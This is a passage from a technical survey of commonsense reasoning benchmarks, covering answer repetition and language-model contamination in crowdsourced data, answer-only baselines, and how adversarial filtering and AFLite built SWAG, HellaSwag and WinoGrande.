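Neither Rashkin and colleagues nor Sap and colleagues published a ranking of the most common answers, which would help to show how much people repeat each other. The closest substitute is a set of totals for ATOMIC, which count each combination of event, question type and answer once. Its 143,176 descriptions of character use only 11,495 different phrases, so each phrase applies to about 12 events on average. On average, a phrase for a mental state occurs about four times and a phrase for an event about twice. Only 47,356 of the 309,515 phrases in ATOMIC occur more than once, but by subtraction these account for about 70% of all its statements.

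Even these totals understate the repetition. *Rule Learning as Machine Translation using the Atomic Knowledge Bank* (2023) notes that nobody seems to have standardised the answers, so the same idea appears in many wordings. For example, after PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, PersonY is both "appreciative" and "grateful", which count as two phrases.

Individual entries suggest which answers may be common. *Evidence-Aware Inferential Text Generation with Vector Quantised Variational AutoEncoder* (2020) gives an ATOMIC example in which PersonX feels "happy" and "comfortable" and the others feel "happy" and "pleased". If "happy" turned out to be very common, readers could not tell from the released Event2Mind file whether a few workers were responsible, because it has no worker column.

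### Answers that a language model wrote

Workers wrote ROCStories, Event2Mind, ATOMIC and CommonsenseQA years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If someone repeats or extends these collections now, some answers may come from a language model.

The newest estimate of AI use is much lower than earlier ones. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws on ChatGPT histories and records of 712,930 study submissions shared by 408 workers on the research platform Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, with no increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with a subjective or personal question, such as one about attitudes or preferences.

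Earlier studies counted different things. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise abstracts, a task that suits such models unusually well. In the survey behind *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used one for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes signs of model use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory. Sehgal and colleagues' 1% is a share of all submissions, including those from studies in which participants only ticked boxes, and they give no separate rate for writing tasks. They also observed only ChatGPT use, while about three quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services as well.

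The platform matters even more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected participants of using a model if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted once per open question, or admitted to using one. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, where the workers for all four datasets were recruited. The samples are small and nobody knows for certain who used a model, but the difference is too large to be chance. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may not all have been independent people.

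When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 participants suspected of using a model named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. One of the other 153 participants did so, and that group most often named someone they knew personally. On a question about data collected by drones, the suspected answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the other answers, but were more similar to each other. A model's answer may therefore look richer than a person's when read alone, although a collection of such answers is more uniform.

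Almost all the suspected participants (41 of 46) came from Mechanical Turk and almost all the other participants came from Prolific, so differences between the platforms' workers could explain part of this. However, the recurring scientists do look like a model's output, since Xu and Malkin got Leonardo da Vinci when they tried the question on ChatGPT.

Researchers do not always remove model-written answers from crowdsourced data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a model. More than half of the 44 excluded these answers, about a quarter kept them with a label, and six kept them without special treatment.

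When a dataset has few writers, one worker's use of a language model can affect a large share of it, even if the average rate of use is low. The busiest CommonsenseQA worker wrote 17% of the questions. If a worker with that share used a language model today, up to 17% of a dataset presented as human-written could come from the model.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose 40 of 100 stored reactions to an event are "happy". Three different situations could produce the same file.

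If 40 of 100 answers are "happy", two prolific workers may have written 35 of them. If the other 65 answers came from 65 different people, five of whom wrote "happy", then counting each worker once lowers the share from 40% to 7 in 67, or about 10%. This check requires only the workers' identities. For a benchmark with right and wrong answers, the equivalent is to use different writers for the training and test sets, as Geva and colleagues recommend.

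Alternatively, the instructions may have included "happy" as an example, or the form may have favoured a single cheerful adjective. Counting each worker once would not help, because the form would have affected everyone. To test this, the researchers would need to randomly assign workers to different forms for the same events. One group could see the original examples, another could see different examples, and a third could simply describe what the person is likely to feel. Before comparing the groups, the researchers would need to merge synonyms such as "happy" and "glad", so that they don't mistake a change of wording for a change of expectation. If "happy" then drops from 40% to 15% when the form changes, most of its original frequency came from the form.

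If people share the expectation, "happy" should stay near 40% whether researchers count answers or workers, and whichever form they use. The causes can also occur together. For instance, people used the phrase "how long" in their questions without seeing any examples, and seeing examples made them use it more often.

A single experiment could test the effects of writers, examples and forms. It would need to assign many writers randomly to several forms, collect only a few answers from each writer, and record who wrote each answer and on which form. No study described here does all of this. Geva and colleagues knew who wrote each answer but could not vary the instructions, and Parmar and colleagues varied the examples with only ten people.

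Language models complicate even this design. If many workers paste answers from the same model, those answers effectively come from one writer under many names. Counting each worker once won't expose this, and neither will separating writers for training and testing, because the model's text will be in both sets. The model's most frequent answers may also stay the same when the form of the task changes, and so be mistaken for a shared human expectation. Researchers could wrongly conclude, for example, that a third of the public would like to have dinner with a scientist. To detect the problem, they would have to record typing and pasting, as Xu and Malkin did, or compare the answers with ones that people wrote in a supervised room.

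## What models can answer without the question

Most datasets lack the records researchers need to separate the effects of writers, examples and forms. But researchers can run a partial-input test using only the finished dataset, by removing the question or story from every item.

Researchers run this test in two ways, which detect different cues. They can train a classifier on the answers alone, as several teams did with the Story Cloze endings, which lets it learn any habit the dataset's writers had. Or they can compare the probabilities that a language model assigns to the answers without any training on the dataset. This model hasn't learned the writers' habits, so it picks the gold answer only if that answer is also the more probable text in general.

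### The prior and the question

With the second method, an answer's score splits exactly into two parts:

log p(answer | question) = log p(answer) + PMI(question, answer)

The prior, log p(answer), is the model's score for the answer without the question. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log [p(answer | question) / p(answer)]. It is positive if the question makes the answer more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if it makes no difference.

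Suppose Maria has just finished her shift at a bakery, and a model must choose between "She went home" and "She went to the airport". Without the story, the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.001. In base-10 logarithms, these priors are −2 and −3. If the story doubles both probabilities, each answer's PMI with the story is about 0.3, and the scores rise to −1.7 and −2.7. "She went home" still leads by 1.0, the same margin as without the story.

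Now suppose that Maria has packed a suitcase and checked her passport. This halves the probability of going home to 0.005 and raises that of going to the airport fiftyfold to 0.05. The PMIs are −0.3 for going home and 1.7 for going to the airport, and the scores are −2.3 and −1.3. The airport now scores higher because its PMI is greater by 2.0, while the log prior of going home is greater by only 1.0.

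A model that sees only the answer choices gets the bakery item right and the suitcase item wrong, while a model that sees the full text gets both right. A high answer-only score therefore shows that a dataset has many items like the bakery one, but not that a model with the full text ignores the question.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, checked this on inference data. They mostly took items that a model could label correctly from one sentence alone and rewrote the context so that a different label became correct. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false when the caption has her in a lush green field, but becomes true when the field is changed to the Sahara. They tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which they had trained on the ordinary data with all its artifacts. On 300 edited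 SNLI items, its accuracy was 76 to 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a sentence that might be true became definitely true. So the model did use the context, though less reliably for some label changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the dataset.

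A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with an experiment in which researchers added a code word to each of an item's two sentences, chosen so that only the pair identified the label. A model could then get every label from the code words without understanding the sentences, but a partial-input model, which sees only one sentence, could not use them.

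Cues that span question and answer may also occur naturally. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time on COPA, the test of causes and effects, when the words of the answers were shuffled. The paper counts this as evidence of superficial cues. However, a jumbled answer containing "hammer" and "foot" still fits a question about a broken toe, and knowing that hammers can break toes is part of common sense.

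### Four benchmarks in 2021

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (*Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, 2021) applied the answer-only test to a 7-billion-parameter language model on four benchmarks it had not been trained on. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the best continuation of a video caption or a how-to text. The gold answers come from the original texts, and a language model wrote the distractors. PIQA items offer two ways of doing an everyday task. Social IQa questions are about people's motives and reactions in situations based on ATOMIC, and WinoGrande questions are about which of two nouns a sentence refers to.

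| Accuracy in % | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Answers only | 51.9 | 71.6 | 36.2 | 50.6 |
| With the question | 70.6 | 78.7 | 48.5 | 59.7 |
| Gap between best and worst set-up, in points | 19.7 | 16.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Given only the answers, the model beat guessing on PIQA by 21.6 points, about three quarters of its 28.7-point margin with the question included. On HellaSwag the share was about 59%. These shares don't measure how often the model ignored the question when it was shown, because on an item like the bakery one, the question supports the answer the model already favors without it.

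The near-chance results also need caution. The WinoGrande answers that Li and colleagues scored were bare nouns such as "house", which leave little room for a cue. In Social IQa, a trained classifier might detect patterns in the answers that an untrained model would miss.

On HellaSwag, larger models were better at guessing the answer without the question. Answer-only accuracy rose from 26.9% for a model with 44 million parameters to 51.9% for the largest, while on Social IQa it stayed at about 36%. Larger models also gained more from seeing the question, which raised HellaSwag accuracy by 2.7 points for the smallest model and 18.7 points for the largest. A rising benchmark score can therefore reflect both better guessing from the answers alone and better use of the question, and researchers need the answer-only score to separate the two.

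The last row of the table shows how much accuracy depended on how the researchers posed the questions and computed the scores. Adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's words tends to favour short answers, and averaging them favours long ones. Scoring by PMI alone subtracts the prior, which Li and colleagues note can lower accuracy. The prompt format also affected accuracy. The same model scored 50.8% on HellaSwag with the worst combination of format and scoring method and 70.5% with the best, so two papers could report very different results for it without any difference in what it had learned.

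Li and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would do much better. Later models have done much better, but the weakness in the benchmark remains. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that about 68% of predictions on HellaSwag stay the same when the prompt is removed.

### From single words to cues without a name

COPA looked almost free of cues when Schwartz and colleagues tried their style classifier on it. But in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019), RoBERTa, a stronger model, chose correctly 59.6% of the time after training on the two candidate answers without the premise.

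To find the cause, they counted how many questions had each word in only one of the two answers, and how often that answer was right. The word "a" appeared in only one answer in 106 of the 500 training questions, and that answer was right in 57.5% of them. For "the", the figures were 85 questions and 38.8%. These cues are weak, and chance alone would quite often produce an imbalance as large as the one for "a". RoBERTa's 59.6% is far less likely to be due to chance, so the model probably combined many small cues, as the classifiers for SNLI and the Story Cloze endings seem to have done.

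Kavumba and colleagues then classed 190 of the 500 test questions as easy because RoBERTa had answered them correctly without the premise in all three training runs. Given the full questions, BERT got 83.9% of the easy ones right and 71.9% of the other 310. RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT relied on the cues, but the cues may explain only part of the gap. An older method, which measures how strongly words are associated in general text and was not trained on COPA's answers, also did better on the easy questions (75.3% against 69.0%), so some of them may be easier for reasons unrelated to the cues. Two similar methods showed smaller differences that could be due to chance.

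In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on several benchmarks with and without parts of the input. On PIQA, it scored 79.5% with the full input, 73.5% with only the two solutions, and 49.5% with only the goal. On CommonsenseQA, removing the question lowered its accuracy from 73.8% to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

The way Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA probably explains this. "Waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" are each the gold answer to one river question and a distractor in the other two, so seeing the words without the question gives little indication of which is correct. The writers' habits that Geva and colleagues detected evidently also left few clues in the answers alone.

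Branco and colleagues also searched PIQA for telltale words, found none strong enough to explain the 73.5%, and inferred that the model used subtler shortcuts. As further evidence, they searched for close synonyms that would change the model's choice when substituted into the text. These substitutions removed 61.5% of RoBERTa's accuracy on PIQA but only 27.4% on CommonsenseQA. The drop shows that the model is fragile, but not what it relied on in the original text.

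Another possible explanation is that the answer reveals the question, as in one of their own examples. The goal is to filter water when camping, and the solutions are a pitcher with a built-in filter and coffee filters. The gold answer describes coffee filters as a cheap and effective way to filter water outdoors. Anyone who reads it can roughly infer the question and then consider whether the pitcher would work at a campsite.

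### Guessing the question from the answers

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four openly available language models the answer choices, but not the questions, from three benchmarks: HellaSwag, the school science test ARC, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most frequent answer position. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it reached 58.5% accuracy.

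One possible reason was that the models might have memorised test items during training. To check this, the researchers showed them the question with four identical copies of the gold answer, with four blanks, or with no choices. A model could identify the correct letter only by remembering the item. Accuracy rose slightly above the baseline in only one case, so the researchers found no strong evidence of exact memorisation. However, the test could have missed memorisation if a model had seen the answers in a different order.

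They also asked the models to judge each choice separately as true or false, which isolates the prior for single answers, log p(answer) in the formula. If a model called several choices true, including the gold one, the researchers gave it the score it would get by guessing among them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the choices together, so they must have compared the choices. On HellaSwag, two of the three models compared did better with single choices, which suggests a prior for individual endings.

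A set of choices contains information that no single choice does. "Waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" together suggest a question about rivers. In one experiment, each model wrote a question that fitted the choices and then answered it. This worked about as well as choosing an answer directly on ARC and MMLU, and in 11 of 12 cases it worked better than answering a random question from the test. In a sample of 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 answered correctly in this way, 43 of the invented questions had an answer among the choices. About 18 of those 43 (42%) had the same meaning as the original question.

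Reconstructing the question can therefore explain some of the success, but probably less than half in this sample, which comes from science exams. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis for HellaSwag because its long contexts made the invented questions hard to interpret, so it is less clear how much reconstruction explains for everyday stories.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks with and without this reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the models saw only the choices, and in at least 25 when they also saw the question. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the choices alone.

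The researchers read 180 reasoning texts from three of the models. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question and chose the gold answer, its question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. The researchers could not rule out that the high match rate partly reflected memorised test items. A written explanation may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although these texts passed several standard consistency checks.

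One item shows how the researchers propose to use such texts. The question asks what would best demonstrate a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and the choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. The researchers fixed this flaw by changing one choice, replacing the engine with a gas stove, and the model then wrongly chose the glass bottle.

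How a model succeeds also affects what its success implies about the items. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding flawed test questions. In that study, models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the choices alone, but slightly less accurate on questions the toolkit flagged for shortcuts. Deleting every item that a model can answer without the question would therefore remove many easy items as well as the faulty ones.

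### Whether a likely answer is a flaw

Li and colleagues hold that all the answers should ideally be equally likely before the model sees the question. Branco and colleagues similarly treat success with partial input as a strong sign of shortcuts. The reasoning is that a commonsense benchmark should test whether a model can work out what follows from a situation, and a model that never sees the situation can't be doing that.

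Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to taking balancing too far. They are responding to Gardner and colleagues, who treat every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious and propose datasets in which each word is equally common under all labels. Roy Schwartz had earlier led the study of Story Cloze endings.

Part of the objection to balancing a dataset is mathematical. Suppose a model trains on four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". To prevent this, researchers would have to balance pairs of words too, then longer combinations. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave no relation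 between text and label for a model to learn.

The other part concerns common sense itself. People are usually happy to receive a gift, though some gifts disappoint. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that readers need such default assumptions because texts leave so much out, and that a perfectly balanced dataset would stop models from learning them. If the two answers are "happy" and "furious" and the event is missing, most people would presumably choose "happy" too. On this view, people's expectations include a prior over events. But Schwartz and Stanovsky don't want models to rely on defaults blindly. They suggest that a model with too little context should sometimes decline to answer or ask for more.

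This objection applies only to priors about the world. It doesn't apply to the Story Cloze cue that wrong endings more often start with a name, since "John was happy" and "He was happy" describe the same event. Both kinds of cue raise an answer-only score, so researchers can't tell them apart from the score alone, but three other kinds of evidence can help.

The most direct test of whether these priors are human would be to have people choose between the answers without seeing the question. Suppose 200 people saw PIQA's solutions without the goals and chose the gold one 70% of the time. The model's 71.6% would then look much like a human prior. If people managed only 52%, the model must have been using something that they did not notice or did not consider relevant. A human score of 70% would still need a follow-up, because people can also spot clumsy wording. Researchers could ask a second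 group how often each solution would work, which directs attention away from the text. None of the studies discussed here reports such scores, so the claim that these priors are human remains largely untested.

Real expectations should help models on any new dataset about everyday life, while the habits of one group of writers should not. The word "not" was typical of wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test, but *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) identifies it as the strongest single-word sign of a right answer in a test where models choose an explanation from three options. Since the word marks wrong answers in one dataset and right answers in the other, it reflects what the writers had to do in each. RoBERTa reached 85.4% on the explanation test from the answers alone.

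PIQA looks different, because the model that Li and colleagues used scored 71.6% from the solutions alone without any training on PIQA. That is close to the 73.5% that Branco and colleagues got from a smaller model trained on PIQA's own solutions. Most of the cue was therefore available to a model that hadn't learned the PIQA writers' habits. The score may reflect knowledge of which household methods work, a general preference for fluent text, or memorised web pages. Branco and colleagues found that 13% of the PIQA items they tested shared word sequences with common training texts, though RoBERTa's accuracy hardly changed when they left these items out.

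Items whose context conflicts with a model's prior show whether the model can set that prior aside, wherever it came from. Someone who assumes that people go home after work will readily drop the assumption on seeing Maria's suitcase and passport. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited captions and the mirrored questions of Balanced COPA both test for this. In one Balanced COPA pair, a woman who hums is in a good mood and a woman who trembles is nervous. Both questions offer the same two answers, so a model that ignores the premise and always makes the same choice gets exactly one right. Maria's two stories are also such a pair, and a model that always predicts that people go home would get full marks on a benchmark that contained only the bakery story.

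## How adversarial filtering works

Partial-input tests use a classifier to find cues in existing datasets. In adversarial filtering (AF), researchers use the same kind of classifier while they build a dataset. If the classifier can identify a wrong answer by its wording, they replace that answer with a wrong one that the classifier labels as real. A lighter method, AFLite, deletes the whole item instead.

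### Swapping the wrong endings

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering (AF) so that nobody would have to write wrong answers. Its items come from pairs of consecutive captions from YouTube videos and films. The first caption and the subject of the second form the context, and the rest of the second caption is the gold answer. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the next sentence begins with "She". The gold answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. Unlike the Story Cloze workers, the people who wrote these captions were describing a video and did not know that their sentences would become right answers.

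The wrong endings came from a language model that the researchers had trained on books and then on captions. It wrote 1,023 different endings for each context. Most used words that suited the topic, but many made little physical sense. Since people had written all the real endings and a machine had written all the wrong ones, any habit of the machine could give the answer away. AF was supposed to remove these habits, in the following steps:

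1. Give each context nine of its 1,023 generated endings as provisional wrong answers.
2. Put a random 80% of the contexts in a training part and the other 20% in a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
4. For each context in the test part, find the easy wrong endings, which are those that the classifier scores below the real ending. Replace two of them with unused endings for the same context that score higher than the ones they replace.
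5. Make a new random split, train the classifier again, and repeat until its accuracy stops falling, ideally near chance.

Each round uses a new split, so every context eventually falls in the test set, and the classifier always scores contexts it did not train on in that round.

Here are two rounds of this on the piano item, with invented wrong endings and scores. To keep the example short, the context has three wrong endings instead of nine, and AF replaces only the lowest-scoring one in each round. Each score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an ending is real.

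| She ... | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| sets her fingers on the keys (gold) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| the piano and is the a | 0.10, removed | |
| lifts the piano onto her shoulder | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| waves at the drummer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pours the keys into a bowl | 0.85, added | 0.40, removed |
| sits down inside the keys | | 0.65, added |

In round 1, the gold answer scores highest, so the classifier gets the item right. AF replaces the ungrammatical ending with the one about the bowl, which reads like an ordinary caption. The classifier then retrains on the changed dataset. AF has made similar swaps in thousands of other contexts, and many of the new endings happen to mention bowls, so the classifier learns that "bowl" is a sign of a generated ending. In round 2 it gives the bowl ending only 0.40, and AF replaces that ending too. Each set of swaps can create a new pattern, so a wrong ending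 can survive one round and be replaced in the next.

The classifier for SWAG combined four stylistic models. A multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, used the lengths of the context and ending and measures of how predictable they were under a language model. A bag-of-words model averaged the embeddings of the words in the second sentence, ignoring their order. A convolutional network processed runs of two to five words. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, received only the 100 most common words, with part-of-speech labels in place of the others.

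To save time, the researchers used only the perceptron for the first 100 rounds. The four models together could still detect endings that the perceptron missed, and their combined accuracy dropped substantially only after the researchers added the other three to the filter. It eventually fell from about 60% to nearly chance. As with partial-input tests, the result depends on which cues the classifiers can detect.

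### Implausible in any context

Some generated endings are odd whatever comes before them. One example from Zellers and colleagues is riding a horse using a hose, which a model could reject without reading the first caption. They recognised that a broad definition of an annotation artifact might include such endings, but chose to filter only for style. AF for SWAG was therefore meant to remove the text generator's stylistic patterns and leave general knowledge about which events are likely, although a classifier given whole words can't separate the two completely.

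An error analysis gives a rough idea of how many implausible endings remained. The researchers asked five workers to choose between the gold ending and the model's choice on 100 questions that their best model had answered wrongly, and to give their reasons. About 14% of the reasons were that the wrong ending was implausible regardless of context, and about 18% were that it was malformed in meaning or grammar. Just over half concerned the particular situation. Implausible endings are probably more common in the dataset as a whole, because a competent model would reject many of them and a sample of its errors would leave those questions out.

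After the filtering, workers on Mechanical Turk checked the items. For each item, a worker saw the real ending and five generated ones, labelled every ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The item qualified if the real ending was among those two. Agreement on the first 1,000 items was good enough that the researchers had just one worker check each of the remaining 112,000 or so. Workers labelled a third of the generated endings likely. A distractor in SWAG can therefore be an ending that a person would readily expect, as long as another ending seemed better.

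When a worker liked a generated ending best and the real one second best, the researchers added an extra question, to the training set only, with the generated ending as the gold answer. In 25,618 of SWAG's 113,557 questions, every ending, including the gold one, came from the language model. The gold answer in these questions describes an event that one worker found convincing but that did not occur in the video.

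When SWAG was released, the combined vote of five workers was correct on 88% of a sample of 100 questions, while the best model scored 59.2% on the test set. Random guessing would score 25%. FastText, a simple text classifier that had scored 67% on SNLI without the captions, scored only 29% on SWAG. A stronger model that saw only the endings scored about 43%, using leftover stylistic cues, the general implausibility of some endings, or both. BERT soon scored over 86%, and the researchers built a successor to SWAG.

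### A stronger generator and a longer text

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) first examined how much AF depends on the language model that writes the endings. They reran AF on video captions with BERT-Large as the classifier. Using endings from SWAG's language model, they could not get BERT's accuracy below about 75%, however many swaps they made. With endings from GPT, a newer model from OpenAI, it fell below 30%. AF can only choose among the endings the generator supplies, so if nearly all of them share a recognisable flaw, swapping them will not help.

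The researchers therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them, starting each round with a fresh copy of BERT. Besides captions, they used passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on topics from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. WikiHow contexts are up to three sentences long. During filtering, AF kept five wrong endings per WikiHow context instead of nine, because GPT wrote fewer good ones at this length.

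Longer endings were easier for both BERT and people to judge. AF reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% on WikiHow items with one-sentence endings, but only to about 40% with two sentences and about 50% with three, because a longer text gives a classifier more evidence that a machine wrote it. A longer text also gives people more chances to notice a mistake. Before any human checks, people answered 93.5% of the WikiHow items with two-sentence endings correctly, and BERT answered 41.1%. On the video captions, whose endings were about a third as long, people answered only 60% correctly and BERT 25.5%.

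The best compromise, which Zellers and colleagues called a "Goldilocks zone", was roughly three sentences of context and two of generated text. At this length the machine's text was often absurd to people, but BERT could not reliably recognise it. One wrong ending, for instance, advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. It has the tone and vocabulary of a driving guide, so rejecting it requires knowing what red lights are for. The right length depends on the models, because a better generator would make fewer absurd mistakes in two sentences and a better classifier would detect more of them.

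The captions needed several rounds of human checks. Workers saw the real ending with five generated ones, and after each round the researchers kept the three wrong endings that workers found least realistic and replaced the other two. They also kept only the contexts on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending. This raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%. The captions also became easier for BERT, which reached 51.7% on them in the final test set, about twice its accuracy before the checks. Although the set-ups were not identical, replacing the wrong endings that people found realistic apparently removed some of the difficulty that AF had added.

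The finished dataset has 70,000 items. At release, people answered 95.6% correctly and BERT-Large 47.3%. A model of the type that had scored 59.2% on SWAG scored 33.3%. The researchers had selected wrong endings that would be hard for BERT-Large, but it still did better than every other model tested, so the endings were not hard only for BERT.

HellaSwag also tests weaker filters on its WikiHow items, without human checks. BERT-Large scored 63% on items filtered with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters. So the difficulty depends partly on how much stronger the tested model is than the filter. Extrapolating from the models of the time, the paper estimates that reaching human-level performance would take a billion hours on a fast graphics processor, unless algorithms improved.

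These scores come from an early generation of models. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models had scored at least 80% on all but two of those released before 2023, and both exceptions test video understanding. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) suggest that adversarial construction may help a benchmark distinguish between leading models for longer, but they could not fully separate this effect from that of the benchmarks' ages.

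### Deleting the predictable items

AF needs a large supply of alternative wrong answers. This is impractical when people have written the whole item and the two answers are nouns in its text. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *WINOGRANDE* with a large set of Winograd schemas, which are pairs of almost identical sentences with opposite answers. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is either too large, meaning the trophy, or too small, meaning the suitcase.

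Experts had written the 273 problems of the original Winograd Schema Challenge, and models were already scoring around 90% on a variant of it. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 40 cents for each new pair of problems they wrote. To vary the topics, they had workers include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. Three other workers then validated each problem, partly by checking that word association alone did not give away the answer.

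The researchers still expected patterns that nobody could see in a single item, because writers unconsciously repeat their strategies. They developed AFLite to find these patterns:

1. Train RoBERTa on about 6,000 of the items, including 1,000 for checking its progress, and exclude these items from the final dataset. Use the trained model to convert each of the other 47,000 or so into an embedding.
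2. Draw 10,000 items at random. Train a linear classifier to predict from their embeddings whether the first or the second option is correct, and record its predictions for all the items outside the draw. Do this 64 times, with a new draw each time.
3. Calculate each item's score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it.
4. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
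5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the remaining items. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 items, or when no more than 10,000 are left.

One item that AFLite detected describes a monkey that loves playing with some balls and ignores some blocks "because he found them exciting". The question is what "them" refers to, and the answer is the balls. Each of the 64 classifiers trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 items and predicts the answers to the rest. An item is therefore left out of training about 79% of the time and receives about 50 predictions. If 43 of those 50 were correct, the monkey item would score 0.86, which is above the threshold, and AFLite would delete it once it ranked among the 500 highest-scoring items. An item with 27 correct predictions would score 0.54 and stay.

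An item with a score of 0.78 may survive the first round because 500 others score higher. If it was predictable because it resembled those items, its score may drop below 0.75 once they are removed, and it stays in the dataset.

The scores also become less precise as the pool shrinks. Removing 500 items per round, AFLite took more than 60 rounds to reduce WinoGrande to 12,282 items. By then a draw of 10,000 included most of the pool, so each item received only about 12 predictions. If the classifiers were guessing and their errors were independent, they would still predict about 7% of items correctly at least nine times out of 12, and those items would reach the threshold by luck. The draws overlap heavily, so the errors are not independent, but some late deletions were probably accidental.

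AFLite takes less compute than AF because it runs the large model only once, to compute the embeddings, and linear classifiers train quickly. AF with BERT as the filter retrains BERT in every round. Researchers can also adapt AFLite to filter only the evaluation items. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes this version, in which the classifiers train only on training items and a round can delete any number of evaluation items.

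### The pattern in the monkey's toys

To measure the effect of AFLite, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each embedding to the single number that best preserved the variation between items. They compared the numbers for items whose answer was the first option with those for items whose answer was the second. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical, was 2.53 before filtering and 2.51 after deleting items at random. A word-based filter, which kept only pairs whose words gave little indication of the answer, reduced it to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12.

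The word-based result shows that most of the difference did not come from individual telltale words. AFLite's figure is less impressive than it looks, because AFLite chose items using the same embeddings that the researchers then used to measure its success. A different representation could still separate the two groups. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. After AFLite, six simple features such as negation and length still distinguished true from false answers better than chance. They did so less well after a filter aimed directly at those features.

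The deleted items show one kind of pattern that the word-based filter missed. In one pair, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks, so "exciting" refers to the balls and "dull" to the blocks. In another, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, so "weak" refers to William and "strong" to Jason. A model can answer all four questions by matching positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words. No single word reveals the answer, since "exciting" would refer to the blocks if the monkey had loved those.

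By contrast, AFLite kept a pair of sentences in which Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six. One of them has less time to get ready for school in the first sentence and more time in the second. A model has to work out what the wake-up times imply, because matching positive and negative words doesn't help.

It is debatable whether the monkey item is flawed. People expect an animal to find its favourite toys exciting, and that expectation is enough to answer the question. But so many writers used the same idea that a model could learn the matching rule without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. AFLite measures only how predictable the answer is, so it deletes the item either way.

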